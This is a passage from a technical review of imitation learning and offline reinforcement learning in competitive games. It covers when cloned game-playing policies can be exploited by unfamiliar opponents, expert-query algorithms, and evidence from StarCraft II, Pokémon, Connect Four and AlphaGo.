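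In the construction, the experts' opening moves lead to a path on which nobody scores. If either player opens differently, the game goes to a gate position that never appears in the records. Each player has one safe action at the gate, which guarantees a score of zero. Any other action allows a reply that makes the player lose a point on every remaining move. The expert knows the safe action, so an opponent who heads for the gate neither gains nor loses against the expert. The learner has to guess, because the games in the family produce identical records and differ only in which action is safe. With three actions, any guess is wrong in two games out of three.

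The result holds even if the learner is given the rules for moving between positions. In the game by Tang and colleagues, such a learner could steer back to positions the expert had visited. But at this gate, each pair of actions leads to a different new position, and the learner can't identify the bad ones because it isn't given the reward. Withholding the reward is odd for a game-playing program, since a chess program, for example, can recognise checkmate. A program given both the rules and the reward could in principle compute good play at the gate without any demonstrations. The theorem is about learners that ignore this information, as plain behaviour cloning does.

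The follow-up paper *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) shows that records can be inadequate even if they cover every sensible deviation. In its three-position example, player 2 moves first, choosing between a quiet position where nobody scores and a guessing game that is worth 1 to player 1 if both play it correctly. Expert player 2s never choose the guessing game, because expert player 1s would win it. So a clone of player 1 never learns how to play it, and a new player 2 can choose it and exploit the clone.

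The paper calls this an irrational deviation because it would lose against the expert. The same problem arises with the four-move checkmate, which is missing from grandmaster games. In the paper's example, the expected Nash gap stays at or above $(H-1)/60$ for a game of $H$ moves. This bound is a small fraction of the maximum, but it grows with the length of the game.

To account for such deviations, the follow-up uses a larger coefficient, $C_{\max}$, which covers opponents who play a best response to any policy, even a poor one. To reach a Nash gap of $\varepsilon$, any method that only reads fixed demonstrations needs, in the worst case, a number of recorded games that grows at least in proportion to $C_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$. Cloning needs at most a number proportional to $C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$, with further factors for the size of the game. It therefore already has the best possible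 dependence on $\varepsilon$ among these methods, and none of them can avoid the dependence on $C_{\max}$ in general.

### When copying is enough

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) prove in *Matching Multiple Experts* that if the experts visit every position, a learner that perfectly matches their frequencies of positions and actions has a Nash gap of zero. Some imitation methods match only the frequencies of positions, which can give terrible play even when the match is perfect. In one of the paper's examples, two players move among three positions and share the reward. The expert pair and a learner pair each spend a third of their time in each position, but they take different actions there, so the experts average 2/3 of a point per move and the learners average −1.

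Real clones copy imperfectly, and even a tiny average error can matter a lot. Bergerault and colleagues construct a game in which one important position comes after a long chain of moves, so it has almost no weight in the average. A clone that is wrong there can have an average error arbitrarily close to zero, yet the best response to it changes completely. They also prove that no fast method can compute the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given copying error unless a fast method also exists for finding Nash equilibria in general two-player games, and none is known. This hardness result covers games in which both sides can gain or lose together, but not one-move zero-sum games, whose equilibria are easy to compute.

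The same paper finds an exception for experts with dominant strategies. A dominant strategy is a best response to whatever the others do, like confessing in the prisoner's dilemma. If all $n$ experts have one, then

$$\text{Nash gap} \le \frac{2n\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the average distance between the clone's action probabilities and the expert's in the recorded positions. No deviation coefficient appears. A player who wants to exploit the clones can do no better than to play like the expert, and so gains nothing by going somewhere unfamiliar. For two players and 50 moves, an $\epsilon$ of 0.0001 guarantees a Nash gap of at most 1.

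Few competitive games qualify, because the best move usually depends on what the opponent does, as in rock-paper-scissors. In chess, a trap is worth setting only against someone who may fall into it. Bergerault and colleagues extend the bound to other games by adding a term for how much a player's best response changes when the other policies change slightly. They suggest that rewarding players for keeping some randomness in their play would reduce this term. But the term can reach its maximum even when the experts visit every position, as in the long-chain example.

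A more useful way around this problem is to use the similarity between positions. The coefficient is infinite for almost any large game when it is calculated position by position, even for Go, where good networks handle new positions well. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* instead calculates a coefficient from features, which are numbers that describe a position and an action. In a linear Markov game, the rewards and the chances of moving to each next position are weighted sums of these features when the other player follows the expert. The new coefficient depends on whether the features that occur against a deviating opponent resemble, on average, those in the records, so it can be small even when the position-by-position coefficient is infinite.

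The features have to omit irrelevant differences between positions and keep the relevant ones. If every position has the same features, the coefficient is as low as possible, but the learner can't distinguish a won position from a lost one.

The paper tested this on a three-by-three grid where two agents race to a corner. Clones fitted the recorded games perfectly with each of three sets of features. The clone stayed exploitable when it had a separate feature for every combination of position and action, and when its features described the relations between positions. With features from a simple neural network, the Nash gap fell to zero. So a clone can sometimes learn the right play for positions it has never seen, but you can't tell whether it has from how well it fits the records. A larger network trained on noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) by plain cloning also remained exploitable.

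### Asking the expert about new positions

A learner that can question the expert can find out what to do in positions absent from the demonstrations. Tang and colleagues proposed BLADES, an extension of DAgger that goes through every way one player could deviate, plays out the resulting games, asks the expert what to do in each position and trains on the answers. This keeps the regret gap small if the expert can recover from any single deviation without losing much payoff. But there can be too many deviations to go through, since a player with two actions in each of 30 positions has more than a billion ways to deviate.

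Two algorithms from Freihaut and colleagues search only for damaging deviations. MAIL-BRO assumes access to an oracle, a subroutine that supplies the best response to any policy. In each round, the learner plays against the best response to its current policy, asks the expert about a position from that game, and shifts its probabilities towards the expert's answer.

MURMAIL does not need the oracle. It uses RL to train an opponent whose reward is the squared difference between the learner's action probabilities and the expert's. This opponent learns to steer the game towards positions where the learner plays least like the expert, and the expert then shows how it would play there. Although MURMAIL relies heavily on RL, the reward is unrelated to winning, and the learner's final policy is still an imitation of the expert's.

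MAIL-WARM, from Freihaut and colleagues' follow-up, separates exploration from copying. It first trains policies to reach each position at each stage of the game while the other side plays like the expert. It then uses these policies to collect the expert's moves in those positions.

| Method | What it needs besides an expert | Expert queries grow as | Effect of halving the acceptable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
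| BLADES | Time to try every deviation | No bound given | Unknown |
| MAIL-BRO | A best-response oracle | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | 16 times as many queries |
| MURMAIL | Ability to play new games | $1/\varepsilon^8$ | 256 times as many |
| MAIL-WARM | Ability to play new games | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 times as many |

None of these guarantees includes a deviation coefficient. When that coefficient is small, plain cloning can need less data than MURMAIL, because cloning's data requirement grows only as $1/\varepsilon^2$. In small experiments by Freihaut and colleagues, cloning was more efficient than MURMAIL in some games where the records covered the relevant positions. Where the records didn't cover them, cloning failed, but MURMAIL still reduced the gap.

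MAIL-WARM's query count also grows with the cube of the number of positions, which rules it out for chess. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* gives a version for linear Markov games whose query count depends on the number of features instead. It also adapts the idea to neural networks and tests it on Connect Four, where the first player can always force a win. Both learners in the test imitate a perfect solver and play first. One is a plain clone, and the other also queries the solver in positions that an exploring opponent reaches.

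| Opponent | Plain clone wins | Clone with expert queries wins |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to exploit the learner | 0% | 21% |
| Solver, noise 1 (strongest) | 0% | 32% |
| Solver, noise 2 | 5% | 60% |
| Solver, noise 3 | 21% | 81% |
| Solver, noise 4 | 40% | 92% |
| Solver, noise 5 (most erratic) | 54% | 97% |

The learner with expert queries does better against every opponent, although neither learner is rewarded for winning. This is good evidence that new positions, combined with advice on how to play them, can repair much of the weakness without making winning the objective. Some weakness remains, since perfect play would win every game and the better learner wins only slightly more than one game in five against an opponent trained to exploit it.

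### Average opponents

The theorems are about the opponent who does the most damage, and the games in the impossibility proofs are constructed to make that damage large. The theorems therefore can't be used to predict how a clone will do against the next person to join a game server. A clone can lose every game to one opponent and still beat another more than half the time. In Connect Four, the plain clone's win rate ranges from 0% to 54% depending on the opponent.

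One inequality that Freihaut and colleagues use in their proof holds for any opponent, including ordinary ones. It bounds how far a clone falls short of the expert by how much their play differs in the positions that arise when the expert faces that opponent. If opening B appears in 1% of the recorded games, an opponent who chooses it in 3% of games makes the position after it three times as common, whereas one who always chooses it makes that position 100 times as common. Across a population of opponents, the clone's shortfall depends on how often they lead to positions it plays badly. That frequency can't be derived from the rules of the game, so measuring it takes experiments with real opponents.

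The assumption that the demonstrators play an equilibrium also matters, because human players don't. A perfect copy of a human player inherits that player's exploitable weaknesses. But records of human games also include unsound openings and the replies to them, which perfect players would never produce, so they may prepare a clone for more opponents than equilibrium records would.

### Recorded rewards do not fill the gap

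The difficulty comes partly from the data, not only from the copying objective. Offline RL also uses recorded rewards, so it can work out which actions win instead of merely repeating them. With a single agent, it can find the best policy if the data cover that policy. But Cui and Du (2022) show in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* that in a two-player zero-sum game, data that cover only the equilibrium are not sufficient.

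The example is a game with one move. Player 1 chooses a row, player 2 chooses a column, and player 2 pays player 1 the amount shown in that cell.

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| $a_2$ | 0 in game one, 1 in game two | 0.75 |

The data contain the rewards for every combination except $a_2, b_1$. The equilibrium is $a_1, b_1$ in game one and $a_2, b_2$ in game two. The data look the same in both games, so no algorithm can tell which one it is in, even with more data of the same kind. Any algorithm therefore has a Nash gap of at least 0.25 in at least one of the two games.

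Cui and Du prove that learning an equilibrium requires data that cover each side's equilibrium policy against every policy the other side might use, a condition they call unilateral concentration. With that coverage, a pessimistic algorithm, which assumes the worst about actions with few records, finds an approximate equilibrium from a reasonable number of samples. The requirement is much like the one for imitation, because in both cases the learner has to know how a strong player responds to a deviation.

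Imitation can even have an advantage over offline RL. Freihaut and colleagues point out that this example is harmless for imitation. The game has just one position, so if the records come from equilibrium players, a clone only has to repeat their move. An offline RL algorithm with the same records would see only one of the four rewards and couldn't tell whether the move was any good. The clone has this advantage only if the demonstrators know what they are doing.

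Two guarantees for RL that plays new games don't depend on a deviation coefficient, because the learner can visit any position it is unsure about and see what the actions there earn. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) gives an algorithm that finds an approximate equilibrium of a zero-sum game without demonstrations. The number of samples it needs grows with the number of positions multiplied by the total number of actions of the two players. *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) gives a guarantee for a method that also learns a model of the game, with a number of games proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Both proofs cover games small enough for an algorithm to keep statistics on every position, so they don't guarantee that a large network will learn as much from self-play.

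In inverse RL, a form of imitation, the learner guesses a reward from the demonstrations and then practises in the game to maximise it. In the single-agent case, this practice prevents small errors from compounding. But Tang and colleagues prove that when players can deviate, inverse RL depends on coverage as much as cloning does in the worst case. The learner can reach the unfamiliar positions, but it can't learn what the expert would do there from either the demonstrations or the practice.

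| Learner | Plays new games | What it finds out in an unrecorded position | Guarantee without coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | No | Nothing | No |
| Offline RL | No | Nothing | No |
| Inverse RL | Yes | Where actions lead | No |
| Imitation with expert queries | Yes | The expert's action | Yes |
| Self-play RL | Yes | The reward | Yes |

For most game programs, a reward is far easier to get than an expert's answer. The rules determine who won, so a program can play itself millions of times and score every game automatically. Connect Four has a perfect solver, but chess and StarCraft II do not, and it is impractical to ask grandmasters to assess a million unusual positions.

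## Copying and reward-based learning from the same recorded games

Neither cloning nor offline RL is guaranteed to play well against an opponent who creates positions missing from the records. Offline RL could still do better in practice, because the recorded results help it distinguish good moves from bad ones. Researchers have tested this in StarCraft II and Pokémon by training similar networks on the same human games with different objectives. Offline RL usually won more, including against scripted bots absent from the records. But these tests mostly measured playing strength. Learning from results also carries a risk, since a recorded move may have succeeded only because the opponent answered it badly.

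### How results change what a policy copies

An offline actor-critic has two parts. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a network that predicts the final result from a position. In the version that Mathieu and colleagues used for StarCraft II, the actor starts as a clone of the human players. The critic $V$ learns from the same replays to predict 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it picks the right winner at 72% of steps. The change in its prediction after a recorded action serves as an estimate of how good that action was. In the simplest version,

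$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r$ is the reward, which is zero until the game ends, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. Training then minimises

$$L = -\sum_t \rho_t\,\delta_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\hat\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\hat\mu$ is the clone. Setting $\rho_t\delta_t$ to 1 everywhere gives the cloning loss. Suppose the critic rates a position at 0.1 and a recorded attack leads to a position it rates at 0.3. Then $\delta$ is about 0.2, and training makes the attack more likely. If the attack leads to a position rated −0.3, $\delta$ is about −0.4, and training makes it less likely. A clone would copy the attack either way. The ratio $\rho$ adjusts for changes in the policy, so an action that the new policy chooses half as often as the clone counts half as much.

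This critic estimates what happens if the recorded players carry on from a position. It could instead estimate what happens if the new policy carries on, and be updated as that policy improves. But the data contain no games by the new policy, so the critic would have to extrapolate, and the policy would shift towards moves the critic overrates. When Mathieu and colleagues tried this, the win rate against the built-in bot rose at first and then fell, while the policy kept moving further from the recorded play. Keeping the original critic fixed prevented the collapse.

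The danger is greater when the critic rates individual actions. If two recorded actions won 50% and 60% of the time, and the network estimates 90% for a third, untried action, a learner that maximises value picks the third. It also raises its estimate of every earlier position that leads there. A program that played new games would start losing and correct the estimate, but an offline learner gets no such correction. Deep Q-learning, which learns this way, won none of its StarCraft games against the built-in bot. Several methods that rate actions but keep the learner close to the recorded ones won 83% to 84%, about the same as plain cloning.

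The offline RL methods that worked in StarCraft II therefore improve on the recorded behaviour once and stay close to it. They can learn which of the human players' habits to drop, but they are unlikely to discover a reply that no human in the records made.

### Six StarCraft II agents from one set of replays

The 1.4 million replays give 2.8 million records, one for each player in each game, totalling more than 30 years of play. All six agents use the same basic network, which takes as an input the rating of the player it is learning from. At test time, the researchers set this input to its highest value, so even the plain clone imitates strong players.

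One agent is a plain clone, and another is a clone with extra training on games won by top players. Two more are offline actor-critics, and the "emphatic" version weights its updates differently to keep training stable. The last two, called MuZero Supervised, learn to predict human actions and results together with a model of how the game develops. One of them also uses the model to search ahead during play. In the evaluation, each agent plays against these six and the built-in "very hard" bot, the strongest built-in bot without unfair advantages.

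| Agent | Elo | Win rate against the bot | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1380 | 88% | 25% |
| MuZero Supervised | 1425 | 92% | 30% |
| Fine-tuned cloning | 1485 | 95% | 36% |
| Offline actor-critic | 1548 | 98% | 43% |
| Emphatic offline actor-critic | 1563 | 97% | 43% |
| MuZero Supervised with search | 1578 | 95% | 50% |

Robustness here is an agent's lowest win rate against any opponent on the panel. The paper's description of robustness as one minus exploitability fits this reading, but the accompanying formula in its appendix doesn't.

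The robustness figures add very little to the Elo ratings. The ratings alone imply scores against the top agent of 24% for the plain clone, 37% for fine-tuned cloning and 46% for the offline actor-critic, close to the actual robustness figures of 25%, 36% and 43%. Each agent probably did worst against the strongest member of the panel simply because it was the strongest, so the robustness figures are poor evidence of how the agents would do against opponents with an unusual style.

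Games against the bot are better evidence, because it is the only one of the seven opponents that did not learn from the replays. The plain clone won 88% of its games against the bot, and the offline actor-critic won 98%. Those win rates are equivalent to a gap of about 330 Elo points, while the two agents' overall ratings differ by 168. Learning from results evidently didn't make the actor-critic more specialised to opponents who play like the replays.

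One bot can't represent unfamiliar opponents in general, though, and this one influenced the agents' design, because Mathieu and colleagues used the win rate against it to tune settings and drop unpromising experiments. When win rates are close to 100%, small differences in them also become large differences in Elo. The agent with search, which has the highest rating, did no better against the bot than fine-tuned cloning.

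Building the clone carefully matters as much as the choice of training objective. The original AlphaStar project's cloned agent, in a version that plays all three races, has a rating of 1171. Mathieu and colleagues' clone is rated 209 points higher, mainly because of better tuning, and the three best offline RL agents are rated 168 to 198 points above that clone. Making the clone favour its most likely actions slightly more also raised its win rate against the bot from 84% to 88%, with no further training.

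### Copying only the best players

If a clone copies mistakes along with good moves, an obvious remedy is to remove weaker players from the records. Mathieu and colleagues tried this and measured the win rate against the bot.

| Games used for cloning | Player records | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Players rated above 3500 | 2,776,466 | 84% |
| Players rated above 6000 | 64,894 | 65% |
| Players rated above 6000, wins only | 32,447 | 51% |
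| Above 3500, then wins by players above 6200 | 2,776,466, then 21,836 | 89% |

Cloning only the best games made the policy much worse. Training on all the games and then fine-tuning on top players' wins made it better, even though the fine-tuning used fewer records than either narrow dataset contained. The network apparently learned to handle a wide range of situations from the full set of games, then learned to make better choices from the top games.

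This fits the idea that a clone needs to see weak play and the replies to it. But the narrow datasets were also more than 40 times smaller. In a separate test, training on a tenth of the full dataset worked nearly as well as training on all of it, but performance fell considerably with less than a tenth. A fair test of breadth would compare 65,000 records from top players with 65,000 from players of every level, which the filtering experiment doesn't do.

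Fine-tuning on wins also falls between copying and learning from reward, because the game results determine what the policy copies. This crude selection raised the plain clone's rating by 105 points, well over half the gain from the offline actor-critic.

### Pokémon against bots and people

A larger set of outside opponents comes from competitive Pokémon, in which two players each bring a hidden team and choose their moves at the same time. Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, built the Metamon project from 475,000 human battles played on the website Pokémon Showdown under the rules of the first four generations of the games. The site's logs show only what a spectator sees, so the researchers had to infer each player's hidden information and reconstruct the battles from both sides.

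The policies read the whole battle so far, which lets them adapt to an opponent's team and habits. The training loss multiplies the cloning term for each recorded action by a weight $w$. In imitation, $w$ is always 1. In one kind of offline RL, $w$ grows exponentially with the action's advantage, which is how much higher the critic rates it than the policy's average action. In another, $w$ is 1 if the advantage is positive and 0 otherwise, so the policy copies only actions that the critic rates above that average.

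Grigsby and colleagues tested the policies against six scripted bots, using deliberately varied teams. As a group, the offline RL policies did clearly better than the cloned ones, and the exact choice of weights made little difference. Offline RL also did better than cloning at every network size when the opponent was a smaller cloned network.

Part of that lead came from a flaw in the data. Spectators can't see a player's choice when it has no effect, for example because a Pokémon is asleep. The researchers filled these gaps with guesses from an early, weak clone. The cloned policies learned to copy the guesses, whereas the RL policies could learn to ignore the bad ones. With better guesses, a clone with 15 million parameters overtook one with 200 million, though it still ranked below the RL policies, whose results did not change. Tolerating bad records is an advantage of offline RL, but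 it is not the same as generalising to new opponents.

The policies then played people on the public ladder. These are their wins and losses under each generation's rules:

| Policy | Gen 1 | Gen 2 | Gen 3 | Gen 4 | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small clone | 54–66 | 20–63 | 25–50 | 41–59 | 37% |
| Large offline RL | 72–60 | 49–56 | 68–67 | 32–42 | 50% |
| Best policy with added self-play data | 148–95 | 75–40 | 76–53 | 68–48 | 61% |

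The ladder pairs players of similar rating, so a stronger policy meets stronger people, and these win rates probably understate the differences in strength. The site corrects for this by estimating the chance of beating a randomly chosen player, which is 41% to 58% for large offline RL and 64% to 80% for the best policy, depending on the generation. But the clone in the table has less than a tenth as many parameters as the RL policies, so the ladder results don't isolate the effect of the training objective. Only the tests against programs compare networks of the same size.

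The gains from self-play data depended on which policies played. Grigsby and colleagues first added two million records of battles between many versions of their policies, with unusual teams, and trained a policy called SynRL-V1. They then tried two ways of adding another two million. In the first, SynRL-V1 played recent versions of itself with realistic teams. The resulting policy beat SynRL-V1 in 59% to 64% of battles, and extra training on the old data didn't produce the same gain. But it improved only inconsistently against people, and its replays suggested that it was playing against them as if they were SynRL-V1. In the second, the researchers returned to varied teams and opponents. They trained their best policy on that dataset with some recent human battles added.

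The paper's best policy copies only better-than-average moves, so it is still a selective form of imitation. It was trained on a much broader set of recorded games than the human battles alone.

The RL policies also had trouble with unfamiliar play, sometimes making nonsensical choices in long battles, particularly against rare teams or uncommon strategies. The best policy's most noticeable flaw was losing battles of attrition, in which players run out of uses for their moves. Its self-play opponents didn't force such battles, so it had little chance to learn to handle them.

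*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor project whose dataset had grown to about 4 million records from human battles and 18 million from battles between programs. Its best policy had an estimated 82% chance of beating a random human player under Gen 1 rules, up from 77% for the best 2025 policy. The estimate rose from 68% to 70% under Gen 2 rules, but fell from 64% to 63% under Gen 3 and from 66% to 64% under Gen 4. The extra records aren't the only difference, because the newer network was smaller and also learned the much more complex Gen 9 rules. Still, millions more battles between programs didn't bring a general improvement against people.

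The paper also describes a competition between programs. The Gen 1 winner, PA-Agent, was first trained only on human battles. Their share of the training data was then cut to 10% over six rounds of offline RL, to avoid learning from poor human decisions. PA-Agent won the final by 50 games to 28. Karten and colleagues do not report a version that kept more of the human data, so the result doesn't show that the reduction helped. It also doesn't show how PA-Agent would fare against people, because its opponents were other programs.

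### When a weak opponent makes a move look good

A recorded win or loss measures how a player did against the opponent in that game. Mathieu and colleagues note that the winner of a game between two weak players would consistently lose to the loser of a game between two professionals. A learner that rates moves only by who won would still treat the weak winner's moves as the better example.

The problem is easiest to see in return-conditioned imitation, which trains a network to predict the recorded action from the position and the total reward the player went on to receive. During play, the user specifies a high reward, and the network produces the actions that came before high rewards in the records. The best-known version is the Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021.

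In a hypothetical game, the learner chooses A or B once. B always earns 5. A earns 10 if the opponent replies badly and 0 if the opponent replies well. The recorded players chose A and B equally often, and their opponents replied badly to A 90% of the time. Every recorded game that earned 10 began with A, so a network trained on these games and conditioned on a score of 10 always plays A.

| Learner | How often it plays A | Average against recorded opponents | Average against an opponent who replies well |
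|---|---|---|---|
| Plain clone | 50% | 7 | 2.5 |
| Return-conditioned, asked for 10 | 100% | 9 | 0 |
| Offline RL, maximising average reward | 100% | 9 | 0 |
| Learner that assumes the worst reply | 0% | 5 | 5 |

In this example, learning from reward makes the policy better against the recorded opponents and worse against the new one. The plain clone's score drops less when the opponent changes and ends up higher, but only because the clone copied the players who chose B. Ordinary offline RL chooses A, as the return-conditioned policy does, because A is the better move against the recorded opponents. So offline RL's advantage over cloning in StarCraft II and Pokémon may not hold against an opponent who punishes moves that used to work.

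Tang, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer*, prove a general version of this. In games without chance, a return-conditioned policy reliably achieves the reward it is conditioned on if the new opponent replies as opponents did in the recorded games that earned that reward. In the example, those are the games in which the opponent replied badly, so the result gives no assurance against opponents who reply differently.

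Return-conditioning had a less severe failure in StarCraft II. Mathieu and colleagues trained an imitation policy with each game's result as an extra input, then set that input to a win when the policy played. This did not change how it played, and the policy seemed to ignore the input. The researchers attribute this to the randomness that opponents introduce and to the method's inability to combine good parts of different games.

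### Assuming the strongest recorded reply

The Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer first relabels each recorded action with an estimate of what the action would earn if the opponent replied as well as possible and the learner then played its best. It then trains an ordinary Decision Transformer on the new labels. In the example, A's label falls towards 0 and B's stays at 5, so a request for a high reward now leads to B.

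To estimate the worst case, the method fits a network using a squared error that, in the main setting, penalises overestimates 99 times as heavily as underestimates of the same size. This pulls the estimate towards the lowest result in the records. For A, with 90% of games at 10 and 10% at 0, the estimate that minimises this error is about 0.8, compared with an average of 9. A second network uses the opposite weighting to estimate the learner's best continuation, and training alternates between the two networks.

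The method makes better use of the games that contain strong replies, but it considers only replies that appear in the data. If no recorded opponent had found the good reply to A, A's label would stay at 10, and the robust learner would make the same mistake as the others.

Tang, Marques and colleagues tested it on Connect Four with a mixture of near-random and near-perfect games. The learner moves first and scores 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The opponents play a perfect move some of the time and a random one otherwise. A third method, ESPER, labels actions with their expected reward instead of their worst-case reward.

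| How often the opponent plays perfectly | Decision Transformer | ESPER | Robust version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 50% | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 70% | −0.57 | −0.42 | 0.02 |
| 100% | −1.00 | −0.98 | −1.00 |

The robust version did best against the three imperfect opponents. As their play improved from 30% to 70% perfect, its average fell by 0.53, compared with 0.75 for the Decision Transformer and 0.86 for ESPER. Against a perfect opponent, all three policies lost almost every game, although the first player can always force a win in Connect Four. The comparison shows that better labels make return-conditioned policies more robust, but not whether they are more robust than a policy that simply copies the recorded moves, because it didn't include one.

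Caution can also hurt performance. Making the error more lopsided improved results in Connect Four at first and then worsened them, because the test opponent played at random half the time. A policy that always prepares for the best reply misses chances to exploit bad ones.

The same paper also reports tests on simulated robots that an adversary tries to push off balance. The robust version had the best worst-case result on five of the nine datasets, ESPER on three and the original Decision Transformer on one. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs.

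According to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025), this method's worst-case labels are accurate only when the two players' actions fully determine what happens next. That holds in Connect Four and chess, but not in Pokémon or most card games. In games of chance, when the second network searches for the learner's best continuation, it can attribute the effect of a lucky card to a good decision, much as the original Decision Transformer does with an opponent's error.

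## Adding self-play to imitation in Go and StarCraft II

Unlike offline RL agents, DeepMind's best-known game programs (AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero in Go, and AlphaStar in StarCraft II) learned by playing new games, mostly against versions of themselves. All three became much stronger than clones of human players, but this doesn't prove that RL beats imitation, though people often cite them as proof. A famous comparison from the AlphaGo paper uses the wrong clone, and AlphaGo Zero's policy also learns by copying. In StarCraft II, RL without human data did far worse than imitation.

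### Where new positions come from

A policy in self-play picks its moves at random according to its probabilities, so it occasionally plays a move that no recorded player chose. For example, grandmaster games don't contain the four-move checkmate. If a policy trained to imitate those games attempts it once in 1,000 games, a million games of self-play will contain about 1,000 attempts. The early attempts may well win, since the policy has seen no examples of the defence. Training then makes the attack more common, and because the learner plays both sides, it also gets more practice at stopping it.

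Once the defence works, the attack stops winning and disappears from the games. Further training can then erase the defence, because later games no longer test it. Plain self-play can also cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, a version that favours rock loses to one that favours paper, which loses to one that favours scissors, which loses to rock again. Each version beats the one before, but none is better against players in general.

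AlphaStar's training method addresses both problems. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) builds on fictitious self-play, an older method in which the learner trains against all its past versions equally often. In rock-paper-scissors, if the past versions are a rock player and a paper player, the best choice is paper, which beats rock and ties with paper. As paper players accumulate, scissors becomes the best choice, and later rock. The newest version keeps changing, but the mixture of all versions approaches equal shares of the three throws. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture of versions converges to a Nash equilibrium.

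Treating all past versions equally wastes many games on opponents that the learner already beats almost every time. Prioritised fictitious self-play instead selects opponent $B$ with probability

$$\frac{f(p_B)}{\sum_C f(p_C)}$$

where $p_B$ is the learner's chance of beating $B$, and the sum covers all the candidate opponents. If $f(p) = (1-p)^k$, the hardest opponents come up most often. If $f(p) = p(1-p)$, evenly matched ones do. Here is how the choice of $f$ affects three invented opponents, with $k = 2$:

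| Learner's win rate against the opponent | Equal shares | Hardest first | Evenly matched first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33% | 0.4% | 10% |
| 70% | 33% | 15% | 45% |
| 30% | 33% | 84% | 45% |

A learner that plays only its past versions faces only strategies it has already used. AlphaStar's league, which grew to almost 900 frozen players, therefore also includes exploiters. Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the main agents, which DeepMind entered in the final tests. Once a main exploiter beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or its time runs out, a frozen copy of it joins the league. The exploiter then restarts from the cloned policy and looks for another weakness. League exploiters look for strategies that beat every player in the league.

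A main agent spends 35% of its games on self-play and 50% on prioritised games against all past players. The other 15% go to past main exploiters and any old versions it can no longer beat.

### AlphaGo's 85% and somebody else's 11%

For AlphaGo, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained a network to predict human moves in about 30 million positions from games on the KGS Go server. It predicted the human move in 57% of test positions. They then trained a copy by RL, playing it against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself and adding a new version to the pool of opponents every 500 updates. After a day and 1.28 million games, the RL network won more than 80% of its games against the original imitation network, with neither using search.

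This result is weak evidence about unfamiliar opponents, because the clone was also the RL network's first training opponent. Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, is a better test, since neither network had trained against it. Pachi chooses each move by simulating many possible continuations, and the RL network won 85% of games against it when it ran 100,000 simulations per move. The paper gives 11% as the previous best result for a network trained only by imitation, so the two figures look like a comparison of play before and after RL.

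The 11% win rate against Pachi belongs to an earlier network, which Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) described in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It predicted 55% of human moves. The AlphaGo paper also quotes a 12% win rate against Fuego, a slightly weaker program than Pachi, but that figure is for a different network, which predicted 44% of human moves. Clark and Storkey (2014) described that network in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*.

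AlphaGo's own imitation-learned policy did much better. In a tournament between programs, Silver and colleagues tested it without search against Pachi, which ran 400,000 simulations per move. It won 55% of games (95% confidence interval 47% to 62%).

Tian and Zhu (2015) also made large gains with imitation alone. In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, they built three versions of a program called Darkforest, all trained purely by supervised learning.

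| Network, playing without search | Pachi's simulations per move | Network's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Maddison and colleagues' clone | 100,000 | 11% |
| Darkforest, first version | 100,000 | 23% |
| Darkforest, second version | 100,000 | 52% |
| Darkforest, third version | 100,000 | 74% |
| AlphaGo's clone | 400,000 | 55% |
| AlphaGo's RL network | 100,000 | 85% |

Tian and Zhu also used a newer version of Pachi than Silver and colleagues did, and let it keep searching during its opponent's turn. When they tested a smaller network against Pachi at 10,000 simulations, this extra search cut the network's win rate from 56% to 43%. Silver and colleagues don't say whether they allowed it in the 85% test. If they didn't, the best Darkforest might have come even closer to AlphaGo's RL network under the same conditions. RL's lead over a good clone against Pachi was probably less than 30 percentage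 points, rather than the 74-point gap between the quoted win rates.

These results suggest that what AlphaGo learned in self-play carried over to an outside opponent. The rise from 55% to 85% against Pachi is a gain of about 266 Elo points, though the gain at equal settings was probably smaller because Pachi ran four times as many simulations against the clone. Beating the clone in 80% of games corresponds to a lead of about 241 points. The improvement against Pachi was therefore roughly as large as the improvement against the familiar clone, but we can't conclude much more than that from one opponent and a wide margin of error.

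The three Darkforest clones predicted human moves about equally well, but their win rates against Pachi ranged from 23% to 74%. The first learned from KGS games to predict one move ahead. The second learned from professional games to predict three moves ahead, and the third was a further-tuned version of the second. Tian and Zhu found that training a network to predict two or three moves ahead raised its win rate against a weaker setting of Pachi by 10 to 15 percentage points.

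### Why AlphaGo's search used the clone

The full AlphaGo program looks ahead before it moves. At each step of a simulated continuation, it picks the move with the highest estimated value plus a bonus

$$u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

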